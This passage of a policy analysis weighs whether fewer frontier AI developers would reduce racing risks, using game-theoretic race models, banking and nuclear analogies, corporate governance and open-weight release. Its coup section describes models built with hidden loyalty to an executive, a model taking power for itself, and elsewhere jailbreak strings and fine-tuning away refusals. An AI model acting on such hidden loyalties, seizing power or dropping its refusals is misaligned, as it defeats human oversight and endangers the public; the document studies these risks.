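Each ally would also want a say. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and consult the others, who could withdraw if they disagreed. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control much of the chip supply chain, which gives them some leverage. In principle they could join European countries in a project without the United States, though Belfield regards this as clearly second best. Belfield cites reports from 2024 that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research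 over five to seven years. That would be €14 billion to €20 billion a year, at most about half of what Anthropic currently spends on computing.

The plan would take years to reduce the number of developers. If the agreement takes a year, and the pilot and one further model take one to two years each, phase 4 would begin after three to five years. Until then the partnership would add a developer at the frontier, unless its members stopped their own training runs to supply it with staff. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven criteria and ranks the allied one first on five, including safety, but last on feasibility. China would stay outside, so the American lead of some months would have to last through the transition. The F-35 programme, on which the plan is modelled, is notorious for running late.

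## Does having more developers make AI development more dangerous?

Belfield ranks a single allied project above competing private ones for safety. Many people who favour fewer developers believe that companies take less care when they have more rivals. If they are right, a policy that adds a frontier developer lowers prices but also makes AI development less safe. Mathematical models give some support to this view and some reasons to doubt it. There is also evidence from banks, nuclear plants and the AI companies themselves.

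### The racing argument

The argument starts with the reward for being first. The company with the best model can charge more for it until competitors catch up, and if AI comes to do most AI research, even a short lead could become very valuable. But safety work slows a developer down. Spending two months testing a model for dangerous abilities delays its release by two months, and chips used for safety research can't be used to train the next model. Each developer also fears that a less careful rival will overtake it.

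*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which one company cuts its testing to release sooner, which gives it an advantage over its rivals. The rivals then cut their own testing to keep up. All the companies end up investing less in safety than they wanted to and hold about the same competitive positions as before.

The argument also requires that a careless company does not bear all the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points out that a serious accident at one AI company would hurt the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident hurt the nuclear industry's. The careless company would bear a third of that loss if three equal companies shared it, and a fifth if five did.

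Safety work does not always slow developers down. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so developers do it however much competitive pressure they face. The argument that competition makes developers less careful applies best to precautions that customers never notice, such as protecting a model from theft or checking whether it would resist being shut down.

A company may keep racing even if it thinks the race is bad for everyone, including itself. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens once the number of firms passes a critical level. For example, suppose three firms are racing, with a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 50. Otherwise, one of them wins a prize of 24, and each is equally likely to win. Each firm expects to gain 0.8 × 24/3 = 6.4 and lose 0.2 × 50 =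 10, a net loss of 3.6. But if one firm quits and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 16 percent, that firm still expects to lose 0.16 × 50 = 8 and has no chance of the prize, so it stays in. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms in this position may sincerely support regulation, because common limits would relieve the pressure to keep pace.

### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of such a race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. The model has five quantities:

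- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- s is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- µ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions is worth one point, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 2 and little if they range from 0 to 20.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another.

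The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all.

Suppose at first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, and it comes to ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the two are equal:

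s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each team gains as much as before by cutting corners but risks less, because it is less likely to win in the first place. With µ = 2 and e = 1, three teams each choose a safety level of 2/3, and the chance of disaster is about 33 percent. Five teams each choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The table gives the chance of disaster for the same µ and e under different assumptions about what the teams know.

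| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, risk rises with the number of teams, how much they know about one another, and the enmity between them. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risk for three teams drops to 0, 25 and 32 percent respectively.

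When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the best team's lead over the second-best, Δ, affects safety. If the best team chooses safety s, the second-best can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it gives up, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. It gives up as long as s is at most Δ/e, so that is the most safety the best team can choose and still be sure of winning. Extra teams raise the risk only because they tend to shorten the lead, which averages µ/(n + 1) for n teams. With µ = 2, the average lead is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

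Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks. If winning depends heavily on skill, a weak team rarely wins a race with many teams. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

The model assumes that each team chooses once, that only one team wins, and that only the winner's safety matters. When e = 1, it also assumes that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Few companies would say this about their competitors. The results are more useful for showing how a race might work than for estimating the danger from AI.

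### What changes in later models

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model of two rival states, a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, and how much depends on how decisive the race is. A lead of half a point gives a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99 percent when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Unless the race is very decisive, it is safer when the states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically.

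A rival can also slow a company down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. If releasing early wins enough customers, both may release too soon. But if the two products share weaknesses, each firm can learn from the other's release and may prefer to wait, sometimes for longer than would be best for the two together. This depends on a firm being able to withdraw a faulty product before it does much more harm, which is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice but not for a model that has escaped its developer's control.

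The size of the danger might also deter racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The firms share a risk of disaster when the better model gets ahead of that knowledge. If racing makes both firms' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety would, two equal firms are better off racing together unless racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 20 percent a year. Even when holding back is better for both, either may still race. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. Holding back becomes harder if the firms can hide their internal models, because one could build a large lead before the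 other noticed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe is. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player no matter who causes it, so the harm does not affect their choice. The conclusions probably differ because the models make different assumptions about how much control a player has over the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger, and its rival can see that it has paused. If a company believes that others will cause the disaster anyway, a greater disaster gives it no more reason to stop.

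*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the number of developers might matter. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. In the main example, three laboratories race through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they had to follow the common rule that is best for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent.

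| Racing laboratories | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 14.6 | 81% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of competition so that three laboratories would race at full speed. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the possible gain from cooperation is 21 percentage points rather than 69.

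The table also assumes that, at a given speed, the industry's total danger is the same however many laboratories it has. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, having more of them does not always make each one race harder, because each has a smaller chance of winning the same prize but would lose just as much business in a catastrophe. Under Gan's formula, the pressure on each laboratory is highest when there are three, and each races no harder when there are five than when there are two. In the cases Gan calculated, the total danger still rises with every laboratory added, because more of them are doing dangerous work.

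The number of developers also matters if some are less careful than others. *To regulate or not* (2019) notes that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which may then win the race. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five. The chance rises even if competition does not change anyone's behaviour.

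### Banks and nuclear plants

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risks. Fewer than ten American banks failed in a typical year in the 1960s, compared with about 200 a year in the late 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley blamed competition for the increase. A bank protected from competition has a valuable licence that it would lose by failing, so it has reason to be careful. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of earning 8 or ruining the bank, with deposit insurance covering the customers. If the licence is worth 10, the bank loses 1 on average by gambling. If competition cuts the licence's value to 5, the bank gains 1.5 on average.

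Keeley studied large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, measuring market power by the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value. Banks with a higher ratio kept more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that lenders considered them safer. The ratio also fell where states let more banks compete. But investors may value a bank highly because it is well run, and good management would also make it safer.

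John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that Keeley had overlooked the borrowers. Banks with few competitors charge higher interest, which can push borrowers into riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that earns $10 or a risky one that earns $14 half the time and otherwise bankrupts it. At 5 percent interest, it keeps $5 from the safe project and an average of $4.50 from the risky one. At 8 percent, it keeps $2 from the safe project and an average of $3 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one.

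Boyd and De Nicoló's paper was theoretical, but in 2006 they and Abu Al Jalal tested the idea on about 2,500 American banks and a large sample of banks from 134 countries. They found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo later showed that both effects can operate at once, so that adding banks lowers the risk of failure at first but raises it past some point.

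Keeley's mechanism carries over to AI more easily than Boyd and De Nicoló's, because AI developers do not lend money to people who then choose how much risk to take. A developer with a profitable business has more to lose from a scandal than one running out of money. A developer also can't lose more than it owns, so if its model caused a trillion dollars of damage, others would bear most of the cost, much as deposit insurers bear losses when a bank fails. More competitors would then make a developer less careful mainly by reducing its expected profits.

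Nuclear power is closer to AI in the kind of accident people fear. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities whose regulated prices had covered their costs sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to spend less on safety. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same period. This controls for lasting differences between plants and any trend that affected all of them. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious breaches of the rules. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and it improved on some measures.

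One likely reason is that a reactor selling at market prices earns nothing when it stops, so its owner has a financial incentive to prevent faults that lead to shutdowns. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in revenue for each day it is shut down. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the reactors' operating performance rose by about 10 percent after deregulation and consolidation, mainly because outages became shorter.

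The study has limits as a guide to AI. The owners weren't racing to invent something, a federal agency still inspected every plant, and no reactor melted down, so Hausman could measure only smaller problems. The new owners often ran several plants, so the number of owners fell as the pressure to make a profit rose. Still, the result counts against the view that commercial pressure always makes companies neglect safety. For AI, this suggests that competition may improve protection against faults that interrupt a paid service, but it gives companies no such reason to guard against dangers inside a laboratory that customers never see.

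### What AI developers have done

AI companies appear to have cut corners under pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to check OpenAI's newest models for dangers, compared with months for GPT-4. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on it, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one.

Some companies have also taken competition into account in their safety policies. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Kaplan told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense for one company while competitors were "blazing ahead".

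Leading executives now say publicly that companies can't solve the problem alone. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is a reason to be cautious about executives' requests for rules, but the employees have less to gain from exaggerating.

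Not all of this evidence shows that competition reduced safety. OpenAI attributed its shorter testing partly to automation, and a good automated test can find in an hour what took a person a week. Nobody knows how much testing the companies would have done without rivals, since their models would have earned less and they might have had less to spend on safety.

Some developers have also delayed or restricted their models. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years so it could run more safety tests, and released it in August. In February 2026 it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity and let only vetted security professionals use some of its abilities. Anthropic has delayed its release schedule and the training of its next models.

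Amodei argues that responsible practices spread between companies, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", because other companies can adopt published safety methods and recruits prefer responsible employers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has an interest in making this argument, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is real too.

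In at least one case, the dates are consistent with developers imitating each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies. Governments were pressing for these policies, so imitation was probably not the only reason. Leading developers created the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about risks. Felstead notes that few details of how the agreement works are public.

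Companies have copied fairly cheap practices, such as frameworks, evaluations and outside testers, more readily than expensive ones. A delay by one leader that others matched would be an exception, but so far Anthropic's postponement has drawn statements of support and no announced delay of equal length. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, but that promise did not require it to slow down.

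In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the three laboratories would also race harder, because the added safety would make speed less dangerous. If one laboratory cut its research almost to zero, the other two would slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a reduction about 27 percent as large as a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are a little more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down as well. An announcement that the firm could soon reverse probably won't have this effect.

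Amodei acknowledges another drawback of leading by example. A company can influence its rivals more when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the field.

### How many rivals, and how close?

The number of developers is a poor measure of how hard they race. Armstrong and colleagues model a race with public information and, at e = 1, maximum enmity between teams. If the better of two teams leads by 0.2 in capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance of disaster. With five teams and a lead of 0.8, the chance is 20 percent. Adding three weak teams to a close pair doesn't change the risk, but adding one strong team near the top of a spread-out field can raise it sharply.

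A race with a clear leader may be as dangerous as a close one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are bitter rivals, a laggard that still has some chance of winning will risk deploying an unsafe version, so the danger falls when it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to win, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

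In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race lasting at least five rounds. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more, but raised that player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, participants were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model.

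The evidence that falling behind matters was weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The results did not support either of the preregistered hypotheses, which concerned the size of the risk and people's attitudes to risk. The experiment used only pairs, so it can't show what a third or fourth competitor would do. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk.

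The leading AI developers are in a close race, and the followers still have a chance of winning. Merging Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would end the race among them, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other followers would still be only months behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A merged national project would face pressure from the same fear.

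It could even cancel the benefit. Suppose we extend Armstrong and colleagues' model so that enmity differs between rivals. The leading American company is 0.25 ahead of another American company, with an enmity of 0.5 between them, and 0.5 ahead of a Chinese one, with an enmity of 1. Each rival then limits the leader to the same safety level:

0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

If the two American companies merge without gaining capability, the leader no longer has to worry about the first rival, but the second still holds it to 0.5. The merger makes development safer only if the combined company also pulls further ahead, or if relations with China improve. Pooling chips and researchers might widen the lead, but it could also make the Chinese government more anxious to catch up.

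A longer lead also helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. A merged American developer with no domestic rival could stop training for 90 days to study its newest model. If its Chinese followers kept improving at the same rate through their own research, the early-December lead of 93 days would shrink to about three days.

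## What risks come from having only a few developers, and does it matter who owns them?

Merging the leading American developers would end the race among them, and fewer developers would be easier to guard and inspect. But a merger would also remove the organisations best placed to notice and resist any misuse of models by the merged developer. The case for merging depends on whether this danger is larger than the dangers of racing and of weaker security and oversight, and on who controls the developers that remain.

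### Seizing power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers to obey the plotters and officials to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. A government that gives these jobs to AI systems could lose that protection.

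A head of state might have military robots built that obey only the head of state. A developer's chief executive might train models that seem to serve their users but secretly serve the chief executive. Those models might then build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which could end up controlling weapons. Or a few people might keep the models that are best at hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

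Rival developers protect mainly against the last two. A competitor with equally good models could examine a suspicious system or defend a network against attack. If there were only one developer, outside examiners would have weaker tools, and no competitor would push the developer to sell its best models instead of keeping them to itself. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the risk is much higher with a single project.

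Rival developers offer less protection against a government. If a president can make every supplier build weapons that obey the president personally, buying from four companies instead of one does not remove the danger. The paper recommends rules for this case, for example that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

More developers also means more people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leaders of each developer have a 2 percent chance of attempting one. If a sole developer's attempt would succeed half the time, the risk of a successful coup is 1 percent. With five developers, the chance of at least one attempt is 9.6 percent. If rivals cut the success rate to 5 percent, the risk falls to about 0.5 percent, but if they cut it only to 20 percent, the risk rises to about 1.9 percent. So five developers are safer than one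 only if they can stop one another fairly reliably, which they probably can't if one is far ahead.

All this assumes AI much more capable than today's, and an AI's loyalties, hidden or open, matter only once armies or governments rely heavily on it. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that the plotters would also have to trust the AI, since they could not easily use people to keep it in check. A model with its own goals could then take power for itself.

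### One flaw, or one theft

If most banks and hospitals use the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, because so many organisations ran the same product.

Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance a year of a failure that disables all its customers. A customer faces the same 1 percent risk whether there is one developer or three. But with one developer, everybody loses service together about once in a hundred years, while three developers whose failures are independent would all fail in the same year only about once in a million years. More developers therefore help where a total failure is far worse than three separate partial ones, as it would be for payments or electricity.

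But the failures may not be independent. Developers train on much the same public text, and trailing developers also train on the leading models' answers. Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Some flaws affect one developer's models much more than another's. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made Google's PaLM 2 comply with 66 percent of harmful requests, but Anthropic's Claude 2 with only 2.1 percent.

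*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each question to whichever of many specialised models suits it best. It cites the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote of independent judges who are each usually right is more accurate than one judge alone. Three models that are each right 90 percent of the time would give a correct majority answer 97.2 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 90 percent if they all made the same mistakes. Several of the paper's authors work for Martian, a company that sells software for choosing among models, so they stand to gain from a market with many models.

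Theft is less likely with fewer developers, because a thief needs to succeed against only one of them. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its best model, the chance of a theft is 10 percent with one developer and 27 percent with three. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, so the chance of theft was probably not small at the time.

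### Outside scrutiny and political influence

Outsiders struggle to check a developer when few people elsewhere understand frontier models. A researcher who reports a danger may also need another employer, and a country with only one developer has no other developer to work for. Quirke and colleagues add that the rush for market share and the dominance of a few firms both give companies reasons to under-test their models and under-report the risks. Their evidence is thin, and having more developers would not end competition for customers.

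Competitors also can't examine models that a company hasn't released, and the most dangerous model may be one it uses internally. A few government inspectors inside a single laboratory might learn more than five rivals could from outside, but only if the inspectors did not depend on the laboratory for information or future jobs.

Having only a few developers may make it easier for them to influence the rules. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily because each member gets a large part of what the group wins. In the free-entry model with S = 100 and F = 3, keeping out a fourth firm is worth $6.75 billion a year to the three already there, or $2.25 billion each. One firm's gain would pay for a very large lobbying campaign even if the other two contributed nothing.

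The leading developers do not all want the same rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. If the companies merged, lawmakers would hear from only one of these sides.

A regulator may also hesitate to punish a company that the country can't do without. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, which left four large firms to audit most big American companies. In 2005 one of the four, KPMG, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of pursuing an indictment that might have destroyed it, and by many accounts the prospect of having only three large firms left influenced them. A government would find it harder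 still to shut down its only frontier developer.

### Fewer sites to inspect

Belfield thinks AI is unusually suited to inspection because so few organisations can do frontier training. An international system could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, each of which does such training only once or twice a year. Many steps in the AI supply chain also have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item on the list of equipment that nuclear exporters control.

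Regulators could then ask for reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. Belfield mentions a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

Having fewer developers makes oversight easier. An agency with 60 qualified inspectors could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only six to each of ten. Agreement is also easier with fewer companies. If every company wants to verify every other company directly, three companies need three arrangements and ten need 45. A shared inspector would remove most of this difference, so it matters most where companies or countries do not trust anyone else to inspect on their behalf.

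Having fewer developers makes inspection easier, but the benefit shrinks as the number falls. Going from ten developers to three helps a lot, while going from three to one helps little more and removes the last competitors who could raise an alarm.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described "rough research note", compares a single project with several on racing, security and power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

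A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, though regulation could do some of that without a merger. The effect on the race with China is unclear. If pooling chips gave the project a longer lead, it would have time to pause. But China might pool its own chips in response, a large bureaucracy might slow the project, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

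A single project would have better protection against spies, but foreign governments would try harder to steal from it. It could also give them more targets than expected, because a larger project has more people and buildings to protect. The American government could instead help several companies protect themselves.

Forethought is most confident that a single project would concentrate power. Companies would no longer compete to sell advanced AI to everyone else, and the project would work closely with the president. A government could build checks into the project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But it could drop such a policy later, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project is "probably net bad" and that nobody should be very confident of the opposite.

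Events since then have supported parts of this argument and weakened others. The note assumed that governments could regulate a race among several companies, but two years later Congress has passed none of the three main bills. However, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, Anthropic could refuse and rely on revenue from its other customers, an option the staff of a single state-backed project would not have had.

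The 2025 coup paper sharpened the warning about power and advised governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explored a project run jointly by several governments. One note in the series includes a draft treaty and tentatively finds such a project feasible and desirable. Sharing control among countries would partly answer the objection to a purely American project, since one president could not command it alone. Forethought calls most of the series work in progress and does not plan to continue it. Critics of Forethought's first comparison made a simpler case for centralising. They expected it to slow progress a great deal, which would be an advantage for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

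### Who can stop a model?

Three developers could be safer than six if overseers can stop the three from making a dangerous release but nobody can stop the six. Developers now differ widely in how they divide this power.

| Kind of developer | Who can halt a model | Who bears the losses | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company (Amazon) | The chief executive, whom the board can replace | Shareholders | Financial auditors and regulators |
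| Founder-controlled company (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Musk and the other shareholders | The same, but other shareholders can hardly force a change |
| Company with a trust (Anthropic) | Management, under a board on which the trust chooses the majority | Shareholders, but not the trustees | The same, and the directors the trust chooses |
| Company under a non-profit (OpenAI) | The chief executive, or the non-profit's safety committee | Investors and the non-profit | The same, and the safety committee |
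| State laboratory | Ministers or officials | Taxpayers | Official auditors and lawmakers, if secrecy rules allow |
| Publisher of open weights (Moonshot) | Nobody, after publication | Mostly other people | Anyone, for the model but not its training data |

In a real catastrophe the public would bear most of the cost, whoever owned the developer.

None of the three leaders is an ordinary listed company. Google's founders hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic described its arrangements in its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. A single special share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining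 49.9 percent, so they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The founders can keep this control while owning very little. Each holds about 240 million shares, and together they own roughly 10 percent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent, so a delay that cost shareholders $1 billion would cost them about $20 million. That reduces their financial reason to hurry, but also what they would lose if the company did badly. If the founders disagree about how to use their special share, it follows the way the public votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

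The trust's power is less direct than its majority on the board suggests. The filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*) that he had found no explicit rule in the filing that the board decides whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees could choose directors who would dismiss the chief executive, but this might take longer than releasing a model.

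The trust's directors may not always have a working majority either. Shortly before Anthropic filed its S-1, one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors from the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a health charity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Under the original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without its consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

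OpenAI's overseers have a more direct way to stop a release. A non-profit foundation appoints all the directors of the commercial company and owns 26 percent of it. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman or a deputy decides whether a model is safe to release, after advice from an internal group. But under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards.

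OpenAI took the first formal step towards a stock market listing in June 2026 (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Aguilar and Bracy, who campaign for closer supervision of OpenAI, write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the OpenAI Foundation would keep control of the company even if it sold its whole stake, because its control rests on a special share. They complain that the company's charter does not define the "safety and security decisions" that the foundation controls. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not.

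OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make his dismissal last. It removed him in November 2023 over a breakdown in trust. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board failed partly because its staff had somewhere else to go. In a country with only one developer, the dismissal might have held. Competition can therefore weaken a developer's overseers, though it also protects employees who speak out.

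Hardly anyone could make such an attempt at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Musk held about 79 percent of SpaceX's votes before the two companies merged, according to regulatory filings. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but investors value it at more than $1 trillion, so Musk probably still controls it. SpaceX is also registered in Texas, according to its *Form S-1* (2026). Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent, for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. At SpaceX, 3 percent would be more than $30 billion of shares.

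Altman argued in June that AI should be widely distributed and not in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Selling shares to the public spreads the profits but does not necessarily spread control, as Anthropic's terms show.

A state laboratory has no shareholders, but secrecy can shield it from outside scrutiny. In December 1949 the US government's Hanford plutonium works deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State for a military experiment. The public learned of it in 1986, when the government released the documents. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because it concluded that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. A government that owned and inspected a frontier laboratory would have the same conflict of interest.

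### When anyone can download the model

The main safety risk of having many developers is that some of them publish their models' weights. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that it had closed their accounts. Nobody can monitor or cut off people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as researchers did to a version of Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200.

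In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use it to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that rivals and eventually open models will match this ability, so a smaller and less expert group could disrupt important computer systems at a critical political moment. Moonshot's poor result in July's test of hacking ability suggests that catching up may take some time. However, open models lag by six to seven months on other cybersecurity tests, and at that rate they would match Mythos at about the end of 2026.

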